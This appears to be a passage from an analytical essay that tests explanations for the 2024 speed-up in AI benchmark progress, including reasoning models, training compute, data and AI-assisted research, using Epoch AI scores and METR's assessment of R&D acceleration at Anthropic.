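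Pairs of similar models give better evidence of a jump. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier model V3, which raised total training compute by about 18%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's data. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3 in July 2025, and the one with extended reasoning scored 5.7 points higher than the one without. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose "Thinking" version scored only 1 point higher than the ordinary one.

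Comparing these pairs can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation reasoning models use when they answer. Epoch AI notes that both arrived within the same few months, as did written reasoning. OpenAI's Pro models, which use even more computation on each answer, scored only 0.3 to 3 points above the ordinary versions. But the ordinary versions already reasoned at length, so this small gap is only weak evidence of how much the first increase in computation helped.

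Something besides reasoning also seems to have contributed to the speedup. Between February 2024 and February 2025, the record among non-reasoning models rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6, which is close to the reasoning models' 14 points a year. Better data could explain this, and so could reinforcement learning that improved a model's answers without teaching it to reason at length. Developers don't publish when they improved their data, which leaves little evidence for process tracing. The reviewer for Epoch AI thinks improved data is a better explanation for the more recent gains than scale-dependent algorithms, because those gains came without much growth in training compute.

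That lack of growth is a serious problem for the compute explanation. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although its final training run probably used less compute. Compute may still have helped indirectly, by allowing more experiments.

Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to rule out. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This difference would be expected if developers had trained for the popular tests. But it would also be expected if models had genuinely improved at programming and mathematics, because reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. WeirdML also has only about a year of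 data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

AI assistance probably came too late to have caused the speed-up. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, almost a year after the estimated date of the speed-up. METR gives reasons to suspect that even this modest estimate is too high.

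### What a decomposition could credit

Nobody seems to have published a variance decomposition of the speed-up. The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues stops in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models.

Such a study would have to divide a change of pace, which is different from dividing progress. If factor j grows by g_j a year and each unit of it adds β_j points, then

change of pace = Σ_j (β_j g_j after the break − β_j g_j before the break)

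A factor that grows steadily and keeps the same effect explains none of the speed-up, even if it caused much of the progress before and after.

Meta's Llama families give a rough value of β for training compute, because within each family training compute grew in proportion to model size. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, ten times as much compute goes with about 8 more points in the Llama 3.1 family and 15 more in Llama 2. If frontier training compute had been growing 4-fold a year before the break, that growth would have had to rise to between 12-fold and 31-fold a year to supply the extra 7.1 points a year.

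OpenAI's training runs grew far more slowly than that. Epoch AI uses estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a threefold increase in almost two and a half years. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, compute accounts for 4 to 8 of the 24 points between the two models. The estimate for GPT-5 could be three times too low, which would raise compute's contribution to 8 to 15 points. Even then, compute would have grown less than threefold a year, so it couldn't explain why progress got faster.

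No one can divide the rest using public data, partly because the ingredients of reasoning models depend on one another. If R1's extra 6.6 points required both reinforcement learning and long answers, each would get credit for 3.3 points under the Shapley formula but all 6.6 under the but-for test.

### What a regression could identify

A fixed effect for each period would absorb any speed-up that all the leading developers shared. But those developers released their first reasoning models a few months apart, which leaves a short window for difference-in-differences. Nobody seems to have published this comparison either, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough one. The table gives each developer's best score up to each date.

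| Developer | End of Feb 2024 | End of Aug 2024 | End of Dec 2024 | End of Feb 2025 | First reasoning model in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 129.1 | 142.7 | 142.7 | September 2024 |
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 130.0 | 134.3 | 141.8 | February 2025 |
| Google | 116.9 | 127.2 | 135.2 | 136.2 | January 2025 |

Between August and December 2024, OpenAI's best score rose by 13.6 points. Anthropic's rose by 4.3 points without a reasoning model, so the difference-in-differences is 9.3 points. With Google as the comparison instead, it is 5.6 points.

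Anthropic is a better comparison for OpenAI than Google is, because in the previous six months Anthropic's best score had risen by 3.5 points and OpenAI's by 2.9, while Google's had risen by 10.2. Anthropic's best score then rose by another 7.5 points when the company released its own reasoning model.

This comparison supports a one-off gain of several points from reasoning, but it covers only three developers, and the scores are imprecise. Anthropic's score of 134.3, for example, has a 90% interval of 129.9 to 138.7. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI made no other improvement that autumn that its rivals lacked.

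The comparison can't explain why scores have kept rising faster since then, because all three developers had reasoning models by the end of February 2025, which left no comparison group. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the slower line would have been. Fewer than 5 of those points came from the initial jump, so the faster rate mattered more. Epoch AI also classifies every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so no regression can separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being recent among those models.

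A theory can fill this gap, but then much of the answer comes from the theory. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute developers have for experiments. They combine this assumption with the steady trends in compute and METR's time horizon, and conclude that halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. If algorithmic progress also depends on researchers' labor, the same trends are compatible with a smaller effect.

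Their model also doesn't fit a speed-up well. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In the model, that would require compute for research and training to start growing 40% faster too, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute grew roughly steadily. They consider the time horizon's growth steady as well, so they and Epoch AI disagree about whether it sped up at all.

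### Is AI now speeding up AI research?

AI assistance came too late to explain the 2024 speed-up, but it may be causing a second one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. A month earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

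The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

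METR also estimated, very tentatively, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, progress without the additional help from AI would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, to give the total speed-up of 1.9. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be larger.

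Anthropic's estimates were fairly close to METR's. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August risk report gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. METR still concluded that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

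Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder than showing that it happened. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other causes besides AI played a large role in late 2025. Infobae also reports two of METR's doubts about the measurement. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

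Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until its record in June 2026. Over the same period, the best score from any developer stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Anthropic went from trailing the leaders to setting the record, and could have done some of that by adopting methods its rivals already used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes all developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

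But the public data leave out Anthropic's newest internal models, which account for part of METR's estimate. thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

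The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while measured progress only about doubled. METR gave these answers little weight, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and question framing.

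Even an accurate productivity figure would overstate how much progress sped up. METR (2026) considers what it means for Anthropic's researchers to produce 8 times as much code. If coding used to take half of their time and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research output.

If algorithmic progress depends equally on research output and on compute for experiments, and this compute stays the same, algorithms would improve 2.83^0.5, or 1.68, times as fast. If algorithms and training compute each supply half of the growth in capability, capability would grow only (1.68 + 1)/2, or 1.34, times as fast. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so the extra code would make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and METR's findings give some reason to doubt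 it.

### The three methods compared

| | Process tracing | Variance decomposition | Regression on observational data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Dated records of one case and a list of rival explanations | An outcome and several factors, measured across many cases | The same, with differences in exposure that are unrelated to other causes |
| Output | Odds for or against each explanation | Each factor's share of the variation or change | An average effect with a margin of error |
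| Main assumptions | The list is complete, and the investigator can judge how likely each trace was | The chosen scale and the rule for dividing joint effects are reasonable | No unmeasured confounding, or parallel trends |
| Typical errors | Leaving out an explanation, trusting a good story, or reading too much into missing records | Treating a share as a fixed strength, or crediting a factor that only moves with the real cause | Mistaking selection or a shared trend for an effect |
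| Result for the 2024 speed-up | Reasoning remains plausible; training compute and AI-assisted research are unlikely main causes | No published estimate; rough figures give training compute little or no credit for the change of pace | No published estimate; a rough comparison gives a one-off gain of 6 to 9 points from reasoning and leaves the faster rate unexplained |
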